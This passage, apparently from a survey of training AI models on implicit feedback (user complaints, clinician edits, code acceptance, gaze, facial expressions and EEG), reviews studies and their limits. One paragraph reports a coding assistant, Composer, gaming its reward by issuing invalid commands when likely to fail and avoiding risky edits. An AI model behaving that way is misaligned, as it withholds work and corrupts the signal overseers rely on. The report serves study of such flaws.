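| New answers where users had complained, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

In the four combinations of model and collection, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-Bench score three times but lowered the WildBench score every time. New answers to random requests gave the highest WildBench score in all four, so much of the benefit came from copying a stronger model rather than from the feedback.

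This may be because a complaint often contains a new request. Someone may ask for a chart, then ask for a label on the vertical axis. An answer written after seeing both messages includes the label, even though the person didn't ask for it at first. Training on that answer teaches the model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make its answers worse when a request is already detailed.

A comparison on LMSYS conversations supports this explanation. A reward model scored the answer written using the complaint higher than the one written without it 19% of the time when given only the first message, and 48% of the time when given both messages.

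### Edits that use information the model lacked

An edited draft shows exactly what the user changed, but like a follow-up message, it can add information that the model didn't have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' edits to notes that an AI product had drafted for 30,000 medical visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input didn't support. A clinician might add a test result that the model never received, or something a patient said outside the recording. The addition may be correct, but a model trained to write it from the same input learns to make up such details.

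The researchers couldn't publish real edits, so they built a semi-synthetic dataset from public hospital records and used it to test a filter:

1. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays.
2. GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written at the time.
3. GPT-5.5 then split the changes into single edits. It labelled each one by whether it changed medical content, whether the patient's earlier notes supported it, and whether it reflected personal style.
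4. The filter undid every unsupported medical edit by deleting what it had added or restoring what it had removed. A stricter version also undid edits of personal style.
5. The researchers fine-tuned each small model on either the unfiltered or the filtered summaries.

Training on unfiltered edits made the summaries cover more of what clinicians had written, but also made them less accurate.

| Model | Overlap with the clinician's medical terms (0 to 1) | Accuracy against the patient's notes (1 to 5) |
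|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.23 before, 0.36 after | 2.32 before, 2.14 after |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 before, 0.38 after | 3.39 before, 1.94 after |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 before, 0.36 after | 2.92 before, 1.95 after |

A developer who looked only at the overlap would have judged the training a success. Models trained with the filter kept much of the improvement in overlap and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained without a filter. In nine cases, the summary from the model trained with the basic filter was at least as well supported as the original model's.

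The stricter filter did less well in this small comparison, matching or beating the original in six cases. GPT-5.5's judgements of personal style matched the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits. Its judgements of medical support matched clinicians' on 78% of the edits checked for one of the three models. The filter therefore probably removes some useful corrections and keeps some unsupported ones.

The 45% estimate comes from real notes, but the training results depend on simulated edits, in which GPT-5.5 revised each draft to match a complete summary. Nurse practitioners judged all 25 sampled edits reasonable. However, a busy clinician might fix only one dangerous error, so real edits might teach a model less about what to include.

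### Code that programmers accept or reject

Many coding assistants show a suggestion in grey text, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company Cursor trains on these choices. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

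0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion raises the expected reward for Cursor's model only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' choices to accept or reject its suggestions, and is ready for the next training step within two hours, so nearly all of these choices are responses to the current model.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of those they saw. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came mostly from showing programmers fewer unwanted suggestions.

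A high acceptance rate can also come from suggestions that are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that focusing heavily on acceptance can favour short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. This measure helps because programmers often accept a suggestion first and check it later, as *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) notes.

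Acceptance of a code suggestion depends on the programmer as well as the code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. On data with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, their model predicted the programmer's choice 92% of the time. Two of its most important inputs were the programmer's past acceptance rate and the version of the editor. The past acceptance rate mainly describes the programmer, though the editor version partly reflects which AI model wrote the code.

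Some programmers accept suggestions more often than others, so a developer could subtract each programmer's usual acceptance rate from the reward to make it depend less on who saw the suggestion. If one person accepts 60% of suggestions and another accepts 10%, an acceptance would give a reward of 0.4 from the first and 0.9 from the second.

Finished code leaves out much of what a programmer did to produce it. GitHub first trained a model to predict programmers' next edits from completed code changes. Because this data contained no abandoned attempts or intermediate steps, the model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Training on recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked better. No single setting suited everyone, though, because users disagreed about how often the model should suggest edits.

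Cursor also trains Composer, an assistant that carries out larger tasks, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that after this training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The team argues that real users expose such faults sooner than simulated tests do, but Cursor also had to track the number of edits to notice this one.

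Companies also have to decide whose behaviour to collect. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained models on suggestions that people on its individual plans accept or modify, unless they opt out. It had already used data from Microsoft employees and reported higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It excludes business and enterprise customers, whose code and working habits may differ.

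## Do gaze and facial expressions reveal preference?

People tend to smile at drawings they like and look slightly longer at the image they are about to choose. In one experiment, a program that tracked eye movements correctly predicted 68% of viewers' choices between two images, even though it ignored where they looked last. But people also smile when they are frustrated and look longer at sentences that are hard to read. So far, gaze seems more useful for judging how sure annotators are than for replacing their choices.

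### Training a sketch generator on smiles

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a generator of simple line drawings. A web app showed people sketches of cats, crabs and other things while a webcam recorded their faces. A neural network measured expressions such as amusement, contentment, sadness and concentration. The researchers compared each measurement with the person's own average because resting faces differ.

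To find out which expressions go with liking, the researchers first asked seven people to rate 30 sketches. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The researchers then recorded the reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches.

Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers. One network learned to predict people's reactions from these numbers, and another learned to adjust the numbers so that the first would predict more smiling and less frowning. In a blind comparison, people preferred the adjusted sketches 2,843 times and the original generator's 1,770 times (62% to 38%). The adjusted sketches also evoked more amusement and less sadness in a separate group of 76 people.

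The new cats had larger, smiling faces, and the rhinoceroses looked more like rhinoceroses. Many of the original sketches were little better than scribbles, so this was a fairly easy test, and it doesn't show whether smiles could reveal which of two good drawings people prefer. The researchers also didn't train a version on ratings, so we can't tell whether recording faces worked as well as asking people for ratings.

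### Other reasons to smile

Jaques and colleagues noticed that people smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, and at their own faces in the webcam feed. One person smiled broadly at a scribble. People also looked sadder and less focused as they saw more sketches during a session.

Some of these problems shrink with more data. People who smile at their own faces may do so regardless of which drawing is on the screen, so the effect should average out if the drawings appear in random order. But if people laugh at a drawing because it is so bad, more recordings won't correct the error, and the generator will learn to make bad drawings.

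Facial expressions can be hard to read even when everyone wants the same thing. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi and paid them according to its earnings. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Six of the researchers then watched the recordings alongside a version of the game that hid what each object was, and tried to rank the three types of object by value.

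On average, the six people put about 60% of pairs of objects in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Only one, who got 78% right, did significantly better than chance. A neural network trained on the recordings could also infer the ranking, and it used people's live reactions to improve the taxi's driving.

Timing also makes it hard to tell what caused a reaction. People may react before an event they expect or some time after it, and some expressions last less than half a second. If someone smiles while reading a long answer, it may be unclear which sentence they are reacting to, or whether they are reacting to the answer at all.

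### Where people look while they choose

Several newer experiments with generators have tracked people's eye movements instead. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each compare 60 pairs of images, for 1,800 comparisons in all. Participants saw each pair with a prompt, pressed a key to choose an image, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They took 11 seconds on average to choose. The researchers had left out badly flawed images, so the differences were often subtle.

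At first, people looked about equally at the two images. About a second before they pressed the key, they began to look more at the image they would choose, and by the keypress they were looking at it about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade and had already found it in other kinds of choice.

The last place a person looked predicted their choice 76% of the time. Without that information, the other measurements predicted it 68% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 74%. These measurements differed only slightly between the two images. People looked at the chosen image for an average of 2.30 seconds, or 52% of the viewing time, and at the other for 2.13 seconds. They also returned to the chosen image slightly more often. Where they looked first did not predict their choice.

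These results give developers little reason to replace choices with gaze. The best clue appears about a second before the person presses the key, so using it would save almost no time, and it gets about a quarter of the choices wrong. The other measurements get about a third wrong. Even if their errors were random, detecting a small preference with them would take about eight times as many comparisons as with the choices themselves (1/0.36², or 7.7).

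The viewers also knew they had to choose, and the gaze of someone who is only browsing images may not shift towards a favourite in the same way. That person might look longest at a flaw, such as a deformed hand. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that training reward models on gaze without any labels "may be premature".

### Using gaze to judge confidence

Gaze may be more useful alongside a preference label, because the label doesn't record how sure the annotator was. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to identify high-confidence choices. Predictions based on the time taken to choose were 58% accurate, and those based on the number of times the person looked from one image to the other were 66% accurate, compared with 55% for always guessing "not high". People switched between the images 0.38 times a second when they had low confidence and 0.31 times a second when they had high confidence,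 so the extra time spent on difficult choices doesn't fully explain the result.

A developer could use this prediction to remove doubtful labels. If it is equally accurate for confident and uncertain choices, removing every label it marks as uncertain would raise the share of confident choices from 45% to 61%. It would also discard about half the data, including a third of the confident choices.

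Giving doubtful labels less weight would waste less data than discarding them. Suppose an annotator picks image A over image B. If their gaze suggests they are sure, the developer might train the reward model to predict a 90% chance that people prefer A, which implies a score difference of 2.2. If their gaze kept switching between the images, the target might be 60%, which implies a difference of 0.41. Developers could also send uncertain pairs to a second annotator. The researchers suggest uses like these but didn't test whether they improve a reward model.

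Asking people how sure they are, as the experiment did, would be simpler than inferring it from their gaze. Gaze might help when people's confidence ratings are uninformative, as with one participant who reported high confidence in 59 of 60 choices. However, the researchers had to leave that person out of this analysis because the ratings hardly varied. Confident annotators can also be wrong, and someone convinced by a false but assertive answer may choose it without looking back and forth much.

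### When longer reading means difficulty

With text, looking longer can be a sign of a worse answer. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people reading pairs of chatbot answers, one answer after the other. The readers spent more time per word on the answers labelled "rejected", and their eyes stopped on each word more often. The differences were small but also appeared in pairs where all three readers chose the same answer. The labels came from the original dataset, so they didn't always match what these readers preferred.

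The preferred answers were longer on average, so a reader could spend less time per word on a preferred answer but more time on it in total. For example, an 80-word preferred answer read at 0.5 seconds a word takes 40 seconds, while a 50-word rejected answer read at 0.6 seconds a word takes 30. A developer who rewarded total reading time could end up rewarding length.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, showed people two answers side by side, so readers could abandon one and go back to the other. They found that people spent longer on the answer they preferred and read more of it. The layout also affected where people looked. In the right-hand answer they concentrated on the opening words, while in the left-hand answer they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few.

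The meaning of a long look depends on the task. It may show interest in an image, confusion over a sentence, or an attempt to check a claim that seems wrong. Developers need some explicit choices from the same task to find out which meaning is most common, though the meaning may still differ from person to person.

### Training on recorded gaze

Grammar is a useful test because the right answer is known and readers slow down or look back when they meet an error. Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, added recordings from 38 readers to DPO training on 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The added loss was

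similarity of the model's internal representations × difference in readers' eye movements

Training lowers this loss by moving the model's representations of the two sentences further apart, especially when readers' eye movements differ between them. The difference in eye movements doesn't show which sentence is better, so the method still needs the label.

On sentences unlike those in training, the original model judged grammar correctly 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO lowered this to 67%, possibly because there was so little training data. Adding the similarity loss raised accuracy to 74% without gaze and 79% with it. Gaze can therefore add useful information to labels, at least for grammar, where slow reading has a fairly clear meaning.

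Chang and colleagues tested whether recorded gaze could predict which chatbot answers people prefer. They used data from 59 online workers, who asked questions about topics they had picked. A webcam tracked each worker's gaze while the website recorded mouse activity. The researchers trained models to predict which answer the worker preferred, then used these predictions to train eight small language models with a version of DPO. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10.

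| Basis for the preference labels | Correct predictions | Gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data made the predictions slightly better but nearly halved the gain from training. The researchers suspect that errors in the webcam data hurt the models' longer answers. The difference between the two gains is only about twice its standard error, so chance may explain part of it.

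Mouse tracking worked best for long answers, because workers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll. Some of the mouse measurements also covered the time when workers were entering their ratings, so movements towards a button may have made the predictions more accurate.

Surprisingly, training on the workers' own choices gave a smaller gain than training on predictions of those choices. Chang and colleagues think this is because each prediction came with a confidence level, which let training give more weight to clear preferences. That explanation would support using behaviour to weight labels, but the comparison isn't exact because the stated choices required a different version of DPO.

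The method also can't score a new answer until somebody has read it, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only the text. Developers would have to show outputs to people again in every round of training.

### Eye movements that nobody recorded

Software can avoid this problem by predicting how people would read a text. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used such predictions in a method called GazeReward:

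1. A small model, trained on recordings of people reading other texts, predicts measurements for each token, such as total reading time and the number of times the eyes stop on it.
2. Another network converts these measurements into the same format as the reward model's internal representation of words.
3. The reward model receives the converted measurements along with the text, either placed before the words or added to them.
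4. The researchers train the reward model on ordinary preference labels, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

The table shows how often the reward models picked the preferred answer in two datasets, OASST1 and HelpSteer2. The figures for GazeReward are the best of three or six versions.

| Starting model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, GazeReward | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, GazeReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
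| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The real gains are probably somewhat smaller, because the test sets had only 416 and 364 examples and picking the best version favours lucky results. Still, nearly every version beat the text-only model, which would be unlikely if the method did nothing.

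The predicted eye movements can't contain any information about the person who chose the answer. The software calculates them from the text, which the reward model already has. If one reader loved an answer and another found it confusing, the software would predict the same eye movements for both.

Gaze predictions can still help a reward model that has few training examples, and these models had only about 6,000 pairs. The prediction software has already learned from other readers which words tend to hold attention, so the reward model may not have to learn this itself. A word count could help in the same way without any gaze data. If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink as the reward model gets more data. Comparing GazeReward with a version that uses word length and frequency instead would show whether eye movements add anything beyond these simple features.

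Predicted gaze also misses some of what real readers do. When Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran one of these programs on the answers from their OASST-ETC reading experiment, it predicted weaker differences between preferred and rejected answers than they had recorded. In pairs where the readers all agreed, none of the differences was statistically significant. Bondar and colleagues added predicted eye movements for 30 more sentence pairs, which hardly changed their results.

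Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used predicted gaze during reinforcement learning. They tried a GazeReward-style reward model, and also a method that leaves the reward model alone and divides its score among the tokens of an answer:

token's reward = answer's reward × e^(token's predicted reading time) / sum of e^(predicted reading time) over all tokens

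For example, if the answer has a reward of 1 and two tokens with predicted times of 0.3 and 0, the tokens' rewards are 0.57 and 0.43. Nouns and verbs generally get more reward than words such as "to".

With PPO, both methods reached their final level in about half to two-thirds as many steps as ordinary training, but the finished models were about equally good. The speed-up may have little to do with gaze, because earlier researchers had also sped up training by dividing the reward according to the reward model's own attention to each token. Galliamov and colleagues didn't compare their method with that one, or with dividing the reward equally among tokens.

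### Consent and covert inference

One clear advantage of predicted gaze is that nobody has to record the user. People can decide not to press a heart button, but they can't easily control every glance or brief expression. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that companies could use gaze to infer people's preferences without their knowledge and then manipulate them. A guess that is right 68% of the time is a poor substitute for a label, but a shop could still combine many such guesses to learn what tempts a customer.

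Asking for consent can also affect the signal, since people who know that a system is learning from their faces may start to perform for it. Cui and colleagues told participants only that their reactions were being recorded "for research purposes". The participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers debriefed them at the end. A company that wanted equally natural reactions from its users would have a reason to tell them as little as possible.

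Websites need permission to use a webcam in a browser, but they can record mouse movements without asking. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, stored no video and anonymised the workers' identities, but they warn that their results may encourage companies to track people who haven't agreed to it. Mouse movements were also the more useful signal in their training experiment, so developers may most want the signal that is easiest to collect secretly.

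## Can preference be read from brain signals?

In a 2026 experiment, a model used brain recordings to predict whether people were satisfied with an image and was right about 81% of the time. But those people were about to press a button to give the same answer, and the method worked less well without calibration for each person. When researchers first trained a text generator on brain recordings, the labels reflected whether film reviews were positive, not whether readers liked the reviews. For now, the technique looks most promising for people who can't speak, type or press a button.

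### What the devices record

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp through electrodes, usually in a cap. The voltages come from large groups of brain cells that are active at the same time. EEG can follow changes that last a few milliseconds, but it shows only roughly where in the brain they began. Blinks and muscle movements also affect the recording.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines infrared light through the forehead. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the returning light shows changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely. But its signal lags brain activity by 5 to 7 seconds, so it is poorly suited to measuring reactions to images that appear in quick succession.

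To get a reward from either device, researchers need a model called a decoder. They record people looking at outputs, collect a label for each output, and train the decoder to predict the label from the recording. The decoder can then score recordings that have no label.

### Steering a face generator

Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020), in *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, used EEG to steer a generator of realistic faces. At the University of Helsinki, 30 people watched generated faces appear at a rate of two per second. They had to concentrate on faces in one category, such as blond or smiling, which made up 20 of every 70. The researchers turned the recordings into new faces in five steps:

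1. They cut out the stretch of EEG around each face's appearance and discarded the 11% of stretches with the largest voltages, to remove blinks and similar disturbances.
2. They averaged the voltage at each of 32 electrodes over seven time windows, which gave 224 numbers per face.
3. A linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, estimated the probability that the face belonged to the category.
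4. Faces with a probability above 0.7 counted as matches.
5. The generator makes each face from a list of 512 numbers. The researchers averaged the lists for all the matches and generated a new face from the result.

Given one face from the category and one from outside it, the decoder scored the face from the category higher 79% of the time. The final faces were better than you might expect from this because averaging 5 to 60 faces cancels many of the decoder's mistakes. If most of the faces it picks are blond, the average will probably be blond too.

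One to three months later, the participants returned and selected every face they thought matched the category, without knowing how the researchers had made each one. They selected the EEG-guided faces 90% of the time, faces made with randomly shuffled labels 42% of the time, and faces made from the decoder's rejects 2.5% of the time. The researchers made the new faces after the recording session and never changed the generator.

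The decoder relied largely on the P300, a rise in voltage that peaked about 0.46 seconds after a matching face appeared. The P300 is larger when something is rare, new or relevant to the task. Here, it mostly showed that a face matched what the participant had been told to look for. Someone searching for old faces would produce it whether or not they liked them.

A second experiment came closer to measuring preference. In the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, 30 volunteers looked at generated faces and paid attention to those they found attractive. The researchers then made new faces for each person and compared them with matched controls in a double-blind test. The new faces matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time. Wells, in *We are “creating control over a very unknown, complex space*, gives the figure as 83%.

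This result reflects personal taste, because the participants decided for themselves which faces were attractive. But they were told to look for attractive faces, so the EEG may have conveyed a decision they had already made, as pressing a button would. The experiment doesn't show that a decoder could detect the same preference in someone who was just browsing.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, used EEG to steer an image generator while people watched. Ten people each memorised a target picture, and their EEG responses to each set of images guided the next. Over ten rounds, they rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. When the researchers compared the EEG scores with these ratings, they left out four of the ten people because of poor recordings, but gave no numerical threshold for exclusion. The task aimed to match a picture rather than please the viewer. In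 a separate task meant to make images more pleasant, the researchers used people's ratings as feedback instead of EEG.

### Training a text generator on film reviews

*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) introduced Cognitive Preference Optimization, which uses EEG to choose between texts and then trains a generator on those choices with DPO. The EEG recordings came from an existing dataset of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. An eye tracker showed which word each person was reading, so the researchers could attach 840 EEG measurements to each word. They gave these measurements and the text to a decoder built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

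The table shows how often the decoder put a pair of sentences in the right order. The researchers tested two versions of Llama 3. They also replaced the EEG with random numbers to check that extra inputs alone didn't help.

| Decoder's input | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

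Adding EEG raised accuracy over text alone by 3.6 percentage points for the first model and 2.5 for the second. The gap between EEG and noise is larger, but it overstates the benefit of EEG because noise made the decoder worse than it was with text alone.

Harada and Oseki took the "right order" for each pair from existing sentiment labels, not from the readers' preferences, and treated a positive sentence as better than a neutral or negative one. The 12 people had read the sentences one at a time and tried to judge their sentiment. If a reader enjoyed a witty attack on a bad film more than bland praise, a decoder that detected this would have scored lower. The experiment therefore tests whether EEG helps to identify a positive tone.

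The researchers then trained three versions of GPT-2 Large, an older text generator, to write more positive reviews. Each version used the same 506 pairs, labelled by the EEG decoder, the text-only decoder or people's sentiment ratings. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the EEG-trained version more positive than the original generator and about as positive as the other two versions, or slightly more so. The similarity is unsurprising, since all three sources were meant to favour positive sentences and probably agreed on most pairs. The pairs also came from fewer than 50 sentences.

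With more training pairs, the generator wrote positive text even where it didn't fit. Given the opening "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", it finished the question, answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film. Someone who wanted to finish a scathing review would probably have preferred the original generator.

### Satisfaction with generated images

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked ten people whether they were satisfied with generated images. Each person judged 130 images, for a total of 1,300 trials. In each trial, they read the prompt for five seconds, saw the image with the prompt for three, and then pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They rated the image again immediately afterwards, and the researchers excluded trials where the two ratings differed.

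The best decoder, which had already been trained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, predicted the button press correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used only the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the press, to avoid detecting the hand movement. Removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas made little difference, so the decoder probably wasn't just detecting preparation to press the button. Removing those at the front of the head lowered accuracy to 75.9%. But electrodes there can also pick up eye movements and frowns, so some of the information may not have come from the brain.

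Excluding inconsistent ratings makes the task easier than it would be in ordinary use. If a fifth of ratings were inconsistent and the decoder could only guess on those, its overall accuracy would fall to about 75%. The participants also knew they had to give a verdict, so the result may not apply to someone who looks at an image without judging it. Many of the prompts tested strict requirements, such as "seven ice cubes and three coins", so the decoder may have partly learned to recognise reactions to obvious mistakes that an object-counting program could also find.

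The researchers then used the decoder to decide when an image needed another attempt. If it estimated less than a 50% chance that the viewer was satisfied, a vision-language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator tried again, up to five times. This process didn't train the generator, so the next user would start with the same model. Five people judged the first and final images from seven generators.

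| Generator | Satisfied with first image | Satisfied with final image | Average rating, first to final (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 2.56 to 3.08 |
| Wanx-v1 | 7% | 18% | 2.62 to 2.91 |
| Wan2.2 Flash | 33% | 65% | 3.34 to 3.81 |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 39% | 80% | 3.31 to 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 3.67 to 4.16 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 55% | 92% | 3.64 to 4.06 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 58% | 95% | 4.13 to 4.23 |

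These gains don't show how much the EEG contributed, because the researchers compared the final images only with the first ones. Rewriting every prompt several times without EEG might have worked as well. But a good decoder could help even if the rewriting did nothing. If each new Seedream 4.0 image had the same 58% chance of satisfying the viewer, a decoder that was right 81% of the time would raise the final satisfaction rate to about 85%, because it would usually stop at a good image. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test retrying at random, or every time, regardless of the EEG.

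Some of the results are also odd. Satisfaction with Seedream 4.0 rose by 37 percentage points, while its average rating rose by only 0.1. An appendix gives the success rate of the strongest generators as around 70% to 75%, well below the final figures in the table.

Zhang and colleagues designed the system for people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which can take away speech and movement. Even an unreliable "try again" signal could be valuable to them. But the recordings came from ten healthy people with an average age of 21.5, so the experiment doesn't show how well the decoder would work for patients.

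### Does EEG add anything to a reward model?

A reward model can score an output from its content, so EEG is useful to most developers only if it improves on that score. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) tested this with 21 people who compared pairs of replies from vision-language models. Real EEG gave better results than noise, and it seemed to carry more information about people's choices than about an AI annotator's. But combining EEG with existing reward models did not beat using the reward models alone.

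The contrast with the film reviews may be due to how strong the starting model was. Harada and Oseki's text-only decoder had learned from only a few hundred sentences, so EEG had more room to improve it. For the same reason, predicted gaze may be most useful to reward models with little training data. EEG could still reveal how one person's taste differs from the majority's, which an ordinary reward model can't capture, but that would require a decoder that works well for that person.

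### Why decoders need calibration

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) measured how badly decoders transfer between people. They used fNIRS to record 25 people who watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird, and analysed data from 23 of them. The decoder had to tell whether the robot or game character was performing well or badly. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of the decoder's flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Guessing would score 0.50.

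| Test | Range across six tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings from people in the training data | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.66 |
| People the decoder had never seen | 0.44 to 0.54 | 0.49 |
| New people, after training on about 20% of their data | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.55 |

For new people, the decoder was no better than guessing, and calibration helped only slightly. Even the result in the first row may be too high. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of 5 to 7 seconds that started 1 to 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If some neighbours ended up in the training data and others in the test data, the decoder was tested partly on data it had been trained on.

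The labels described how well the robot or character performed, not what the viewer thought of it. Some participants called watching the lunar lander and Flappy Bird "boring", and a viewer who has stopped paying attention may have no reaction to decode.

Zhang and colleagues say that their EEG decoder's performance is also still limited without calibration for each person. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026), a study on recreating pictures from the EEG of people looking at them, found that decoding consistently worked much less well across people than within one person. A company that wanted to use EEG would therefore have to collect ordinary ratings from each new user first.

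Brain signals are more promising for training robots from human reactions. When people notice a mistake, their EEG shows an involuntary response called an error-related potential. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this response is appealing as a reward because it lets people give feedback without interrupting the task. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), researchers added decoded error signals to the task's own reward. Training went faster with the decoders of nearly all 12 people tested, including some decoders that were only moderately accurate.

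That success doesn't carry over easily to text and images. Each of the 12 people had their own decoder, and the task's reward could correct some of the decoder's errors. It is also a clear mistake for a robot to drop a block, but not for a generator to produce an image in an unpopular style.

### Music that relaxes the listener

A brain measure can also define a goal that is different from preference. Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models* (2026), trained a music generator to increase alpha waves, EEG rhythms of 8 to 13 cycles per second that are associated with relaxed wakefulness. They recorded 49 people with a single-sensor headband, first with their eyes closed and no music, then while listening to one of 43 tracks. The reward was

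(alpha power with music − alpha power before) / alpha power before

If alpha power rose from 10 units to 12, the reward was 0.2. A reward model was trained to predict which of two clips would have the higher reward. MusicGen, which makes music from text descriptions, was then trained with reinforcement learning to produce clips with higher predicted rewards.

The predicted reward rose from about −3 to 9 during training. When people listened to the generated music, however, their alpha power fell below the baseline with both the trained and the original generator. It fell less with the trained one, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.38). The baseline may explain part of the fall. Alpha waves are strongest when people rest with their eyes closed, so anyone who opened their eyes for the music would probably have produced less alpha whatever was playing.

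Even if the training had worked, it would have produced relaxing music, which isn't always what people want. Someone choosing songs for a party might prefer the tracks with the lowest rewards. A dull track could also relax a listener who would rather hear something else. The researchers chose alpha power to promote calm, and it is a reasonable reward for that purpose. It is misleading only if a developer treats it as a measure of what listeners like.

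### Reverse inference

Inferring a mental state from brain activity that has several possible causes is called reverse inference. In a well-known example from 2011, The New York Times published a claim that people literally love their iPhones, based on activity in the insula, a region deep in the brain. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack replied in a letter, signed by 44 other neuroscientists, that insula activity could reflect several different processes. In studies of decision-making, it was more often associated with negative emotions than positive ones.

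Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, had already examined such inferences using Bayes' rule, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Applied to liking an image, the rule is

P(liking, given the response) = P(response, given liking) × P(liking) / P(response)

Suppose a person likes 30% of the images they see. A certain brain response follows 80% of the images they like, but also 40% of the others, because surprise causes it too. The response then follows 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52%, of all images. When it occurs, the chance that the person likes the image rises from 30% to 0.24/0.52, or 46%, so they still probably don't like it. If the response followed only 10% of the other images, the chance would be 77%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how rarely the response occurs without liking, which researchers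 can't learn by studying only images that people like.

The P300 is a risky measure of preference because rare and unexpected things increase it. A beautiful image might produce a large P300, but so might an image of a hand with seven fingers. Reward-related activity is also ambiguous, since people can want something without liking it.

Training a decoder on people's ratings avoids the crudest form of this error, because the decoder learns how recordings and ratings go together instead of relying on an assumption about what a brain region does. But what it learns may hold only in situations like those in the training data. If dissatisfied people in that data were mostly reacting to mistakes, the decoder may have learned to detect surprise. It could then misread someone's delight at an unusual style as disappointment.

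### What a convincing study would need

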